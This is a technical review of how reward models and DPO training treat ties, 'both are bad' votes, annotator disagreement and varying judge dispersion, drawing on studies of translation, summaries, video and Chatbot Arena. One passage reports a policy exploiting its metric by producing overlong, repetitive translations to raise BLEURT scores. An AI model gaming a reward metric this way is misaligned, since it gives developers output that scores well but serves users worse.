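A fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces A's vote share, which here is P(A wins) + ½ P(tie). Subtracting B's share from A's cancels the tie terms, so the difference between the two Bradley-Terry probabilities must equal P(A wins) − P(B wins) in the Rao-Kupper model. Solving for the learned reward gap proves the formula.

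The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so it pulls the gap towards zero. Its size never exceeds log((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.22 for ν = 2, 0.96 for ν = 5 and 1.62 for ν = 10. To show that this matters, Liu, Ge and Zhu cite an earlier analysis of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. Ten reward models trained on that data gave 83.6 per cent of the pairs an average gap between −0.6 and 2.94, where losing half a unit is substantial. However, those models used the Bradley-Terry loss, so their gaps would already include any shrinkage.

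The paper also proposes a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, the algorithm treats the network's current gap as the learned gap in the formula, solves for the true gap, subtracts the bias and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss.

Taken literally, this correction goes in the wrong direction. The loss is lowest when the number put into it matches the vote, which is 0.58 in the example above. If that is the corrected gap, the network's own gap must be 0.33, even further from 1. For the network to learn a gap of 1, the developer has to shrink its gap with the formula before putting it into the loss. The experiments may have used this version, since the paper compares its method with losses that subtract a margin, which also lower the gap first.

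The experiments applied the correction to DPO on HH-RLHF. With Pythia-160M, a very small open language model, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 53.3 per cent for ordinary DPO, 55.8 per cent with ν = 2, 60.4 per cent with ν = 5 and 59.6 per cent with ν = 10. With the larger Pythia-2.8B and ν = 5, the corrected model beat ordinary DPO 55.8 per cent of the time when Llama 3 was the judge and 53.7 per cent when Qwen2 was, excluding comparisons the judge called ties.

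The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the method removes the bias. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, and the shrinkage never changes that. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, corrected and uncorrected training would rank every pair identically. The improvement probably comes from how the altered loss weights different pairs during training. The baseline was also low, at 53.3 per cent. A simulation with known rewards tests the bias more directly. In it, the tie model estimated the reward gaps more accurately than Bradley-Terry did, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 on average.

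None of these tests used a dataset in which people had labelled ties. In another experiment, Liu, Ge and Zhu asked Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Llama 3 answered yes for 847 pairs and Qwen2 for 3,553, or about 0.5 and 2 per cent of the data. Judges with ν = 5 would declare a tie in 58 per cent of pairs whose rewards differ by 1, so that value fits these two labellers poorly.

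The researchers then trained on samples with different proportions of ties. The tie-aware version of DPO did better against ordinary DPO as the proportion rose, and its advantage was largest when every pair was a tie. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so all reward gaps start at zero, where the tie loss has no gradient. A tie-aware policy trained only on ties should therefore hardly change. Its advantage in that case is evidence that training on forced verdicts for near-equal pairs harms a model, but it is little evidence that the tie loss helps.

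### Dropping, forcing and modelling side by side

Chen and colleagues tested all three treatments on the same data, using DPO for training. They sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese or French sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human reference. For each sentence, the best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the pairs were ties. In each tied pair, they labelled the translation with the marginally higher score as the winner.

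The researchers had no such scores for summaries, so they trained a DPO model on all the human comparisons in TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and used its reward gaps to find ties. For each prompt, they labelled the pair with the smallest gap a tie, which gave about 14,000 ties, or 15 per cent of the data.

Ordinary DPO did best when the researchers dropped the tied pairs. Adding them, each with a nominal winner, lowered the quality of the translations and summaries at nearly every distance from the reference model. This supports the Llama 3 developers' practice of dropping ties. Adding the tied pairs also kept the policy closer to the reference model, as one would expect if a pair with no real winner should keep the odds the reference model gave it.

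The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions of DPO trained on the same ties without losing quality. They matched ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, with a smaller KL divergence. In one comparison on summaries, with the same β throughout, a reward model preferred the output of ordinary DPO trained with ties to human-written summaries 58.6 per cent of the time, against 68.0 per cent for the Rao-Kupper version and 68.8 per cent for Davidson's. With only 256 reference summaries, the gap between the two tie models is noise, but the roughly ten-point difference from ordinary DPO probably isn't.

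The effect on rewards is clearest in held-out Chinese-English pairs. The table gives the average reward gap between the nominal winner and loser at β = 0.1, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties dropped | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| DPO, ties forced | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao-Kupper version | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
| Davidson version | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

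When the researchers dropped ties, the average reward gap on tied pairs was still close to zero, but only because large positive and negative gaps cancelled out. Chen and colleagues found that this model gave most tied pairs a win probability near 0 or 1. A gap of 13 means odds of about 440,000 to 1 in favour of one of two translations that BLEURT scores almost identically.

The inflation in the worked example cannot explain this, since two equally good responses get a gap of zero there whether or not the developer drops ties. That example assumes many verdicts on each pair. Here the network was trained on one verdict per pair, always between the best and worst of 32 translations. It never had to score two responses alike, so it learned to separate any pair it was given. Keeping ties in the data therefore both corrects the scale and teaches the network which differences do not matter.

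More of that benefit comes from the data than from the formula. Chen and colleagues used the fitted gaps to classify held-out pairs as clear or tied, where guessing would be right half the time. With the Rao-Kupper decision rule, accuracy was 60.1 per cent for DPO without ties, 67.0 per cent for DPO with forced ties and 73.1 per cent for the Rao-Kupper version. With Davidson's rule, the figures were 65.3, 71.0 and 73.8 per cent. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training gave over half of the improvement in each case, although it damaged the outputs.

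Modelling ties also did not reliably prevent the policy from exploiting the metric. The Chinese-English model trained without ties at β = 0.1 wrote translations three times as long as the references, which raised its BLEURT scores but lowered its scores on another metric, COMET. The two tie-aware versions avoided this on Chinese-English but produced the same kind of long, repetitive output on French-English at low β.

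The study's main weakness is that no human judge declared any of these ties. BLEURT may give similar scores to translations that a reader would easily tell apart. The summary ties came from a DPO model trained on the same comparisons, which is somewhat circular. As a check, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in every tied summary pair and retrained ordinary DPO. The win rate rose from 58.6 to 60.9 per cent, so the direction of those labels seems to have carried little information. They also did not tune ν, and human ties might need different values.

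### Human ties in video

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of videos, each pair made from the same prompt. For each pair, the annotators answered "A wins", "tie" or "B wins" on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. The researchers then trained two reward models that differed only in their loss. One used the Bradley-Terry loss and the other used the Rao-Kupper loss with ν = 5, a value they chose by experiment.

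The results resemble those for translation. On held-out data, the Bradley-Terry model gave many tied pairs sizeable score gaps, as if annotators had a clear preference. The Rao-Kupper model gave ties gaps close to zero and kept the gaps for clear wins large. These results are better evidence than machine-labelled ties can provide, but they concern the reward model's scores, not the videos that a generator learns to make from them. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their final reward model, VideoReward, can still give high scores to videos that people find much worse. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a method for training fast video generators, fits its reward model with the same loss and the same ν.

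*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs from pass-fail labels on single videos, because five annotators agreed 77 per cent of the time on those labels but only 55 per cent of the time when they compared videos in pairs. A pass paired with a fail counts as a win, and a pass paired with another pass counts as a tie, which the model is trained on as half a win for each side.

Pairs of two failed videos are left out because one failure can be much worse than the other. One video may show a slightly bent finger and the other a person with three arms, and labelling them a tie would teach the reward model to ignore the difference. Two videos that pass both meet the standard, but the same objection applies to a lesser degree, because no annotator said they were equally good.

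Adding these ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6 to 78.3 per cent, but the generator trained against it improved more. Its VideoReward score for motion quality rose from −0.10 before training to 0.33 with ties, compared with 0.17 without them. Lian and colleagues attribute this to how the reward model scores good videos. If it learns only from wins and losses, nothing limits how far apart two passing videos may score, so a few can get extreme rewards for some irrelevant feature, which the generator then learns to reproduce.

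The training algorithm divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so shrinking all gaps between rewards by the same factor would have made no difference. The ties must have changed the shape of the distribution, and the best videos in each group did stand out less. An accuracy test on clear wins would almost entirely miss this kind of change.

### How much better?

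A tie indicates that the difference between two responses is small. Judges can also report that a difference is large, and several methods use such reports to set the reward gap. The developers of Llama 2 asked annotators to rate the strength of each preference and subtracted a larger margin from the gap for stronger ones, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) recount in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. This margin, m, replaces the constant α in the fixed-margin loss. Using it made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on clearly different responses. A later alternative, the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, multiplies the ordinary loss by m rather than subtracting m from the gap.

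The scaled loss and the margin loss can give very different gaps. Suppose 60 judges find A much better, which the developer codes as m = 3, and 40 find B slightly better, coded as m = 1. Ordinary Bradley-Terry ignores the strength of each preference and learns a gap of log(60/40) = 0.41. The scaled loss treats the votes as 180 against 40 and learns 1.50. The margin loss learns 2.40. Both of the larger gaps depend on the developer's choice of 3 and 1, and nothing in the data supports either gap. The ordinal models that Agresti described avoid this problem by estimating the boundaries between "slightly better" and "much better" from the verdicts.

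Ratings of strength also vary between annotators, even those who agree on the winner. Chittepu and colleagues therefore ask which of two pairs shows the larger difference in quality. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the current reward gap between C and D becomes the margin for A over B. The training step treats that margin as a fixed number, because otherwise the network could reduce its loss by reversing the preference between C and D.

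They tested the idea with DPO on Llama-3.2-3B and UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the responses. They used the score differences to determine which of two preferences was stronger, and selected these pairs of preferences in two ways. In balanced selection, every preference is the stronger one of a pair equally often, while in random selection, strong preferences are the stronger one more often and the weakest almost never are. Win rates are measured against ordinary DPO, with a larger reward model as the judge.

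| Training | Accuracy on test pairs (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2 | |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 | 54.9 |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9 | 61.3 |
| Loss scaled by score difference | 72.1 | 53.7 |
| Compared preferences, balanced | 80.0 | 57.8 |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1 | 62.4 |

Balanced selection produced by far the most accurate model, mainly because it did better on weak preferences, but random selection produced better responses. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that balanced training makes the model overfit to weak preferences, which are noisy, and learn too little from strong ones. Random selection is in effect a milder form of dropping near-ties. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models trained with ordinary DPO write better text when tied pairs are left out of training, even though they then score those pairs badly.

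The results held up when GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences. With 5,000 training pairs, random selection won 62.2 per cent of contests against ordinary DPO, compared with 56.9 per cent for margins based on the scores. However, no human made these comparisons, and people may find it harder to say which of two differences is larger when one pair concerns a recipe and the other a tax question. Some of GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons also ended in ties, which the researchers discarded.

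### Tests with equally good answers

Standard tests of reward models count how often the better response gets the higher score, so they cannot detect arbitrary preferences between equally good responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) added a set of 102 prompts, called Ties, to test for these preferences. One prompt, which asks for a colour of the rainbow, has seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

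A reward model earns credit on Ties if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. It earns more if the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. If a model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" scores of 6 and 2, and the incorrect answer "brown" a score of 1, the order is right, but the gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the gap between "green" and "brown". A policy trained on these scores would have a stronger incentive to always say "red" than to avoid "brown".

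In mid-2025, the leading models scored between about 67 and 91 per cent on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model overall, got 81.2 per cent, and a smaller model from the same series got 67.4. A 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss got 88.3 per cent. So a large network can learn to give equivalent answers similar scores without a tie term in its loss, at least when the answers are short and clearly correct.

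The test compares one gap with another, so doubling every score doesn't change the result. It can therefore detect a model that scores one colour well above other equally correct ones, but not a model whose gaps are all inflated because its developers dropped ties. Ties scores also predicted performance on other tasks less well than scores on most other parts of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues point out that none of those tasks directly required the skill that Ties measures.

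Papers differ on whether they include the Ties subset. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses all six parts of the benchmark, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties because its evaluation method needs one correct response per prompt, as in the other five parts.

Reward models can also produce ties, by giving two responses the same score, and benchmarks differ in how they count them. According to *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, published tests usually exclude ties when calculating accuracy, so a model can appear more accurate if it ties on hard pairs. VisionReward tied on 21 per cent of pairs and was right on 71.3 per cent of the rest, which put it second of nine models. When the benchmark counted ties as errors, VisionReward fell to seventh, and PickScore, which produced no ties, rose from fifth to second.

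Liu, Liu and colleagues score ties without penalising either habit as such. They count a reward model's answer as a tie when the gap between its two scores is below a threshold, and for each model they choose the threshold that gives the most correct answers out of "A", "B" and "tie". On motion quality, random scores get 59 per cent right by this method, presumably because annotators tied about that many pairs and random scores do best when every pair is called a tie. VideoReward gets 66 per cent. On the pairs with a clear winner, VideoReward gets 75 per cent right and random scores 50 per cent, so a test without ties makes its advantage look more than three times as large, at 25 points instead of 7.

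## Does a tie mean equal quality, an easy prompt or a divided audience?

In the Rao-Kupper model, judges declare a tie only when the difference they perceive is too small to report. Real judges declare ties for other reasons too. When judges are forced to choose, their votes can also split evenly even though each judge has a clear preference.

### Four reasons for an even verdict

Suppose a judge overlooks an error in one of two proofs and thinks they are equally good. This judge perceives no difference, but would care about the error if somebody pointed it out. A judge who notices that one reply has "colour" and the other "color", and doesn't mind, is indifferent. More time or expertise might give the first judge a preference, but not the second.

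A judge comparing two eulogies, one funnier and the other more moving, may see the difference and care about it but be unable to say which eulogy is better. Economists and philosophers call such options incomparable.

A single judge can fail to perceive a difference between two answers, be indifferent between them, or find them incomparable. Disagreement requires at least two judges, as when half want a blunt answer about a failing marriage and half want a gentle one.

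Indifference and incomparability are easy to confuse because the judge declines to pick in both cases, but a small improvement to one reply can distinguish them. If a judge is indifferent between two replies, correcting a typo in one should make it the favourite, whereas correcting a typo in the funny eulogy probably leaves the judge as torn as before. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) stresses that the options alone don't determine whether someone is indifferent or finds them incomparable. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a consumer may still be exactly indifferent between two baskets of them.

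*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) models incomparability with a judge who has several utility functions and states a preference only when all of them agree. Suppose the funny eulogy leads by 3 on humour and trails by 2 on feeling. The judge stays undecided until the eulogy's score on feeling rises by more than 2. A Rao-Kupper judge with a threshold of 1.1, who perceives two responses as equal, will prefer one of them once it improves by just over 1.1, whatever the pair. With incomparable responses, the range of ties depends on how sharply the criteria conflict, so a single threshold for the whole dataset cannot describe it.

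Forced choice hides these distinctions. According to *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), it records a choice in the same way whether the judge had a clear preference, found the choice morally weighty but felt conflicted, or thought it too trivial to matter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers generally collect alignment data through forced choice, which can make a fully rational judge look error-prone. A Bradley-Terry model would treat that judge's inconsistent choices as noise. The objection has some experimental support. In a 2022 study cited in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, people who could defer a choice chose more consistently than people who had to make one.

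### When both answers are bad

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for either answer, declare a tie or say that both answers are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Ties made up 18.7 per cent and "both are bad" 17.0 per cent.

In their model, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of an acceptance threshold. The acceptance threshold is an absolute standard, whereas the indifference threshold applies to the difference between two answers, so a voter can reject both answers and still find one much worse than the other.

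People seem to treat "tie" and "both are bad" as different verdicts. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tracked votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, the share of votes for a winner fell by almost as much, and the share of ties stayed flat. Among votes for a winner, the stronger chatbot's share showed no trend in 2024. "Both are bad" votes also became more common when the same voter judged the same pair again, so voters probably became harder to please as better chatbots arrived.

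*CoArena* (2026), a system for rating AI agents, stores "both unacceptable" under its own label but counts it as a tie in the ratings, because it expresses no preference. On votes like Chatbot Arena's, this would shrink the gaps between ratings as rejections became more common. Suppose 64 per cent of votes name a winner, and two thirds of those go to the stronger chatbot. Counting all other votes as half wins gives a rating gap of 0.43 in log-odds. If rejections then replace 14 percentage points of the votes that name a winner, roughly the rise in 2024, the gap falls to 0.34, although voters who name a winner still favour the stronger chatbot by two to one.

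Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, gave "both bad" a probability of its own. They extended the Rao-Kupper model with an imaginary bad chatbot whose score is always zero. If φ is the exponential of a chatbot's score and λ is the tie parameter (Rao and Kupper's ν), then

P(A wins) = φ(A) / (φ(A) + λφ(B) + 1)

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + φ(A) + φ(B))

B's chance of winning has the same form as A's, and ties get the remaining probability. With λ = 3, voters reject both answers 33 per cent of the time if both chatbots score 0, but only 2 per cent if both score 3. Bradley-Terry cannot distinguish these cases, because the gap between the scores is zero in both.

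The extra verdict, "both are bad", gives the scores a meaningful zero point, but that point shifts when voters' standards change. In fourteen unchanged pairs of chatbots that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. For two equally strong chatbots, the formula would lower both scores by 0.5 in response to that rise.

### Ties on easy prompts

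Rating systems usually treat a tie as evidence that two competitors are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on three sets of Chatbot Arena votes: 106,000 on text, 24,000 on answers found by web search and 30,000 on images. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the votes were draws, which suggests that "both are bad" votes were counted as draws.

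They ran four rating systems through the votes in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after draws, but still counted draws when measuring accuracy. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 3.0 per cent for Elo, 1.1 per cent for Bradley-Terry, 0.7 per cent for Glicko-2 (a later chess system) and 0.5 per cent for TrueSkill (developed for Xbox games). These gains are small; Elo's accuracy on the search data, for example, went from 43.9 to 45.0 per cent. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from ignoring draws.

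Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, each from 0 to 5, to find out what predicts a draw. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If a third of votes on other prompts are draws, about 46 per cent of votes on the easiest prompts are. Almost any chatbot can give the one right answer when asked for the capital of France, for example. The difference between the chatbots' ratings hardly mattered. Only the tenth of battles with the largest rating differences produced noticeably fewer draws, by 4 to 11 per cent.

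That last finding is weaker evidence against the tie models than it looks, because most of the chatbots were not very far apart in strength. If equally strong chatbots tie a third of the time, the tie rate at a gap of 1, or about 174 Elo points, is still 27 per cent in the Rao-Kupper model and 31 per cent in Davidson's. Ratings would therefore predict ties poorly even if one of these models were exactly right.

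The results show that a draw can be poor evidence of equal strength. Suppose half the prompts are so easy that two chatbots always tie, and the stronger one wins 88 per cent of the time on the rest. Counting draws as half wins gives an overall gap of 0.80, while ignoring them gives 2. The larger figure better describes how the chatbots compare on the harder prompts.

The same draws are useful evidence for a reward model, which scores individual responses to a given prompt. If both responses say "Paris", they should get equal scores. The correct gap is 0 on the easy prompts and 2 on the hard ones, and a reward model can learn both because its scores depend on the prompt, whereas a chatbot's rating has to be one number for all prompts. So although ignoring draws improves ratings, that is no reason to delete ties from reward-model training. In the 2024 translation experiments, a model trained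 without ties gave translations of nearly equal quality hugely different scores.

### Thresholds that vary

If some prompts produce more ties than others, the tie parameter ν can depend on the prompt. Frick and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and output a score for each of 130 chatbots, together with a tie coefficient. An easy question can then have a high tie rate without bringing the chatbots' scores closer together on harder ones. A reward model could predict ν from the prompt in the same way.

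Ameli and colleagues let the threshold depend on the competitors instead. They fitted both tie models to 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 chatbots. With one threshold for all pairs, the errors on ties exceeded 10 per cent. A separate threshold for each of the 3,455 pairs would fit better, but would need too many parameters. Their factored tie model therefore builds the threshold for chatbots i and j from two contributions:

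α(i, j) = g(i) · f(j) + g(j) · f(i)

g(i) is a list of k numbers that the model estimates for chatbot i, and f(i) is a list of k numbers that the researchers fix in advance. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. Ameli and colleagues considered multiplying the two chatbots' contributions instead of adding them, but a low contribution from one chatbot would then suppress the whole threshold.

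The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties per pair, with pairs that have more votes counting for more. For the held-out columns, the researchers fitted the models to 90 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest.

| Threshold | Rao-Kupper, fitted data | Rao-Kupper, held-out data | Davidson, fitted data | Davidson, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
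| Factored, k = 1 | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| Factored, k = 10 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| Factored, k = 20 | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

Ten factors cut the held-out error by about half. Twenty factors fit the original data even better, but they overfit and predict new data about as badly as a single threshold does.

The factored threshold also improves the predicted numbers of wins and losses on the fitted data. In the Rao-Kupper model, twenty factors cut the error from 48.2 to 34.3 for wins and from 69.9 to 32.2 for losses. On held-out data, ten factors cut the error for wins from 54.5 to 26.3 but raised it for losses from 29.1 to 38.6. The gain per vote is small even on the fitted data, where twenty factors lower the average negative log-likelihood from 1.0095 to 1.0050. The rankings hardly change. Across thirty versions of the models, including some with correlated errors, the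 rank correlation between any two rankings was at least 0.96.

A chatbot's factors also don't explain why it ties often. It may give the same standard answers as its rivals, or it may have been on the site when visitors asked easier questions.

### A bell curve for two camps

Thurstone excluded split groups because his law describes a group's impressions of each specimen with a single bell curve. Suppose, for example, that everybody values a plain response at exactly 0, while half the judges value a political joke at around 2 and the other half at around −2. Each judge's impression has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Across the group, the joke has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. A bell curve with those values puts 35 per cent of impressions within 1 of the plain response, but the true share is 16 per cent. The most common impression in the bell curve is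 that the joke is about as good as the plain response, which few of the judges think. A tie button could help to expose the difference between the two shares.

The bell curve also gives the wrong vote shares against other rivals. If the rival's value rises from −1 to 1, the joke's actual share of the vote falls from 58 to 42 per cent. The bell curve predicts a steeper fall, from 67 to 33 per cent, because it places many judges in the middle who would change sides. Raising the joke's dispersion is therefore only a rough substitute for describing two camps.

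### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several judgments per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the differences in score. Not counting pairs on which everybody saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about the winner on 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses on 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

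These rates alone don't show that the annotators have different values. If four interchangeable judges vote on a pair with a reward gap of 2, noise alone makes them disagree 40 per cent of the time, which is close to the MultiPref figure. Strong preferences in both directions are harder to explain by noise, though very noisy judges could produce them too.

Zhang and colleagues therefore read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the causes, allowing more than one for each pair.

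| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38 | 44 |
| Format | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear prompt | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

One MultiPref prompt is about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, so it is easy to see why people would disagree about which is better. The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not mistakes. They are probably right, but they already knew that the annotators had disagreed, and it is easy to find a plausible reason afterwards. A better test would be to have the same annotators judge the same pairs again, because their verdicts would often reverse if the disagreements came from noise rather than settled preferences.

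Developers can easily lose this information before training starts. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps disputed pairs from these two datasets and HelpSteer3, but counts each tie as half a vote for each side, so four ties and a two-two split both produce a soft label of 0.5.

Standard reward models also fail to identify contested outputs. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the annotators' combined scores. On new pairs, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most saw a tie, and 1.34 where they had strong preferences in both directions. The model scored divided pairs more like agreed ones than like ties. Bradley-Terry models had the same problem, even when the researchers trained them on every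 annotator's vote instead of the majority's.

### One score from many opinions

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited data from a divided group ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory that here equals a response's average probability of beating a randomly chosen one. The theorem assumes that judges compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give each response any score.

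The proof uses the fact that fitting stops when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Predicted wins increase with score, so the response with more wins must have the higher score. The full proof also allows for a small penalty on large scores.

Their example shows how far this can be from average utility. Three groups of judges value responses A, B and C as follows. The fitted scores in the last row are illustrative calculations, with C's score set to zero.

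| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60 per cent of judges | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30 per cent of judges | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10 per cent of judges | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

A has more than twice B's average utility and beats it by 60 votes to 40, yet B gets the highest score because it beats C by 90 to 10, while A beats C by only 60 to 40. If the dataset contained only comparisons between A and B, A would score 0.41 higher than B. The learned preference between two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the judges saw.

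Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. If slightly more than one in six of A's supporters falsely said that C was better than B, A would get the highest score. Paid annotators seldom know enough about the other votes to try this, but an organised group of users might.

In practice, a preference dataset may contain only one pair for each prompt, and the network has to generalise from one prompt to another. The theorem then describes a tendency more than an exact result. Responses tend to score well if they beat most of the alternatives in the data, even narrowly, and strong preferences from some people don't raise their scores further.

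Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry ranking matches average utility if the judges' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. Case V makes the same assumption, and contested outputs violate it because judges' opinions of them vary more.

Average utility is sometimes a better goal than Borda count, but not always. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, but the information matters enormously to the few who need it. Average utility favours mentioning the grants, while Borda count does not. But a system that gives extra weight to intense preferences can serve a small group with extreme views, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

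Votes alone cannot show which response has the higher average value. Suppose all the judges value A at 0, half value B at 3 and the other half value B at −1. The vote is tied, and B's average is 1. If the two halves instead value B at 1 and −3, the vote is still tied, but B's average is −1. No method that uses only the votes can distinguish these two groups, including the researchers' own proposal of learning a distribution of scores for each response.

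## When can comparisons show that one response is judged more variably than another?

Thurstone's Case III assumes that opinions of each response follow a bell curve and that errors are uncorrelated. Responses then differ only in their means and dispersions, so votes provide more information than they would if opinions could follow any distribution. Under these assumptions, comparisons can show that people judge one response more variably than another, but only if the judges compare enough different responses and vote often enough on each pair.

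### Three responses and two rankings

Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a dispersion of 0.5, B has a mean of 0 and the same dispersion, and C has a mean of 1.5 and a dispersion of 3. A and B might be competent, conventional poems, and C a daring one.

In Case III, the chance that one response beats another is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the difference in their means divided by √(σ1² + σ2²). For A and B this ratio is 1/0.71 = 1.41, so A beats B 92 per cent of the time. For C and B it is 1.5/3.04 = 0.49, so C beats B 69 per cent of the time. For C and A it is 0.5/3.04 = 0.16, so C beats A 57 per cent of the time.

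Case III ranks C first because C has the highest mean. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair ranks A first, with scores of 1.50 for A, 1.34 for C and 0 for B.

| Result | Case III (%) | Bradley-Terry fit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 92 | 82 |
| C beats B | 69 | 79 |
| C beats A | 57 | 46 |

With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 136 in total, C wins 125 and B wins 39. Bradley-Terry ranks the responses by these totals, so A's large margin over B outweighs its narrow loss to C. Case V, with normal errors, gives the same order. The order also depends on how often each pair is compared. If judges compared A with C more than 1.8 times as often as they compared each of the other pairs, Bradley-Terry would put C first.

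Judges prefer B to C 31 per cent of the time, but B to A only 8 per cent of the time, so a developer might reasonably want the policy to write A despite C's high mean. The equal-noise model does rank A first, but only because it estimates C's mean wrongly, and the same error can favour a bad response.

Equal-noise models place high-dispersion responses too close to the level of their rivals, which underrates the good ones and overrates the bad ones. Suppose several responses are compared with ordinary rivals that have a mean of 0 and a dispersion of 0.5. A response with a mean of 1.5 and a dispersion of 3 wins 69 per cent of the time. A model that assumes a dispersion of 0.5 for every response fits that win rate with a mean of only 0.35, and so ranks the response below an ordinary one with a mean of 0.5. A bad response with a mean of −1.5 and a dispersion of 3 wins 31 per cent of the time,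 and the model gives it a mean of −0.35. The model therefore ranks it above an ordinary response with a mean of −0.5, although its true mean is much lower.

### A pattern that equal noise cannot produce

A developer who sees only the three vote shares can still tell that Case V is wrong, because the shares violate a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) defines the condition as requiring that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x beats z at least as often as the larger of those two proportions. In the example, C beats A 57 per cent of the time and A beats B 92 per cent of the time, so C should beat B at least 92 per cent of the time, but it does so only 69 per cent of the time.

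Neither Case V nor Bradley-Terry can produce this pattern. Both treat all comparisons as equally noisy, so a larger difference in means always gives a larger vote share. C's lead over B is also the sum of its lead over A and A's lead over B. Given the first two vote shares, both models predict that C should beat B about 94 per cent of the time.

Unequal dispersions can break the strong condition, but not a weaker one, moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires x to beat z at least as often as the smaller of the two proportions. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) describes He and Natenzon's result that vote shares satisfy the moderate condition exactly when they depend on a utility gap divided by a distance between the two options. With a distance, going from x to z directly is never longer than going via y. The quantity √(σ1² + σ2²) is such a distance, so Case III always satisfies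 the condition. In the example, x beats z 69 per cent of the time, which is above the required 57 per cent.

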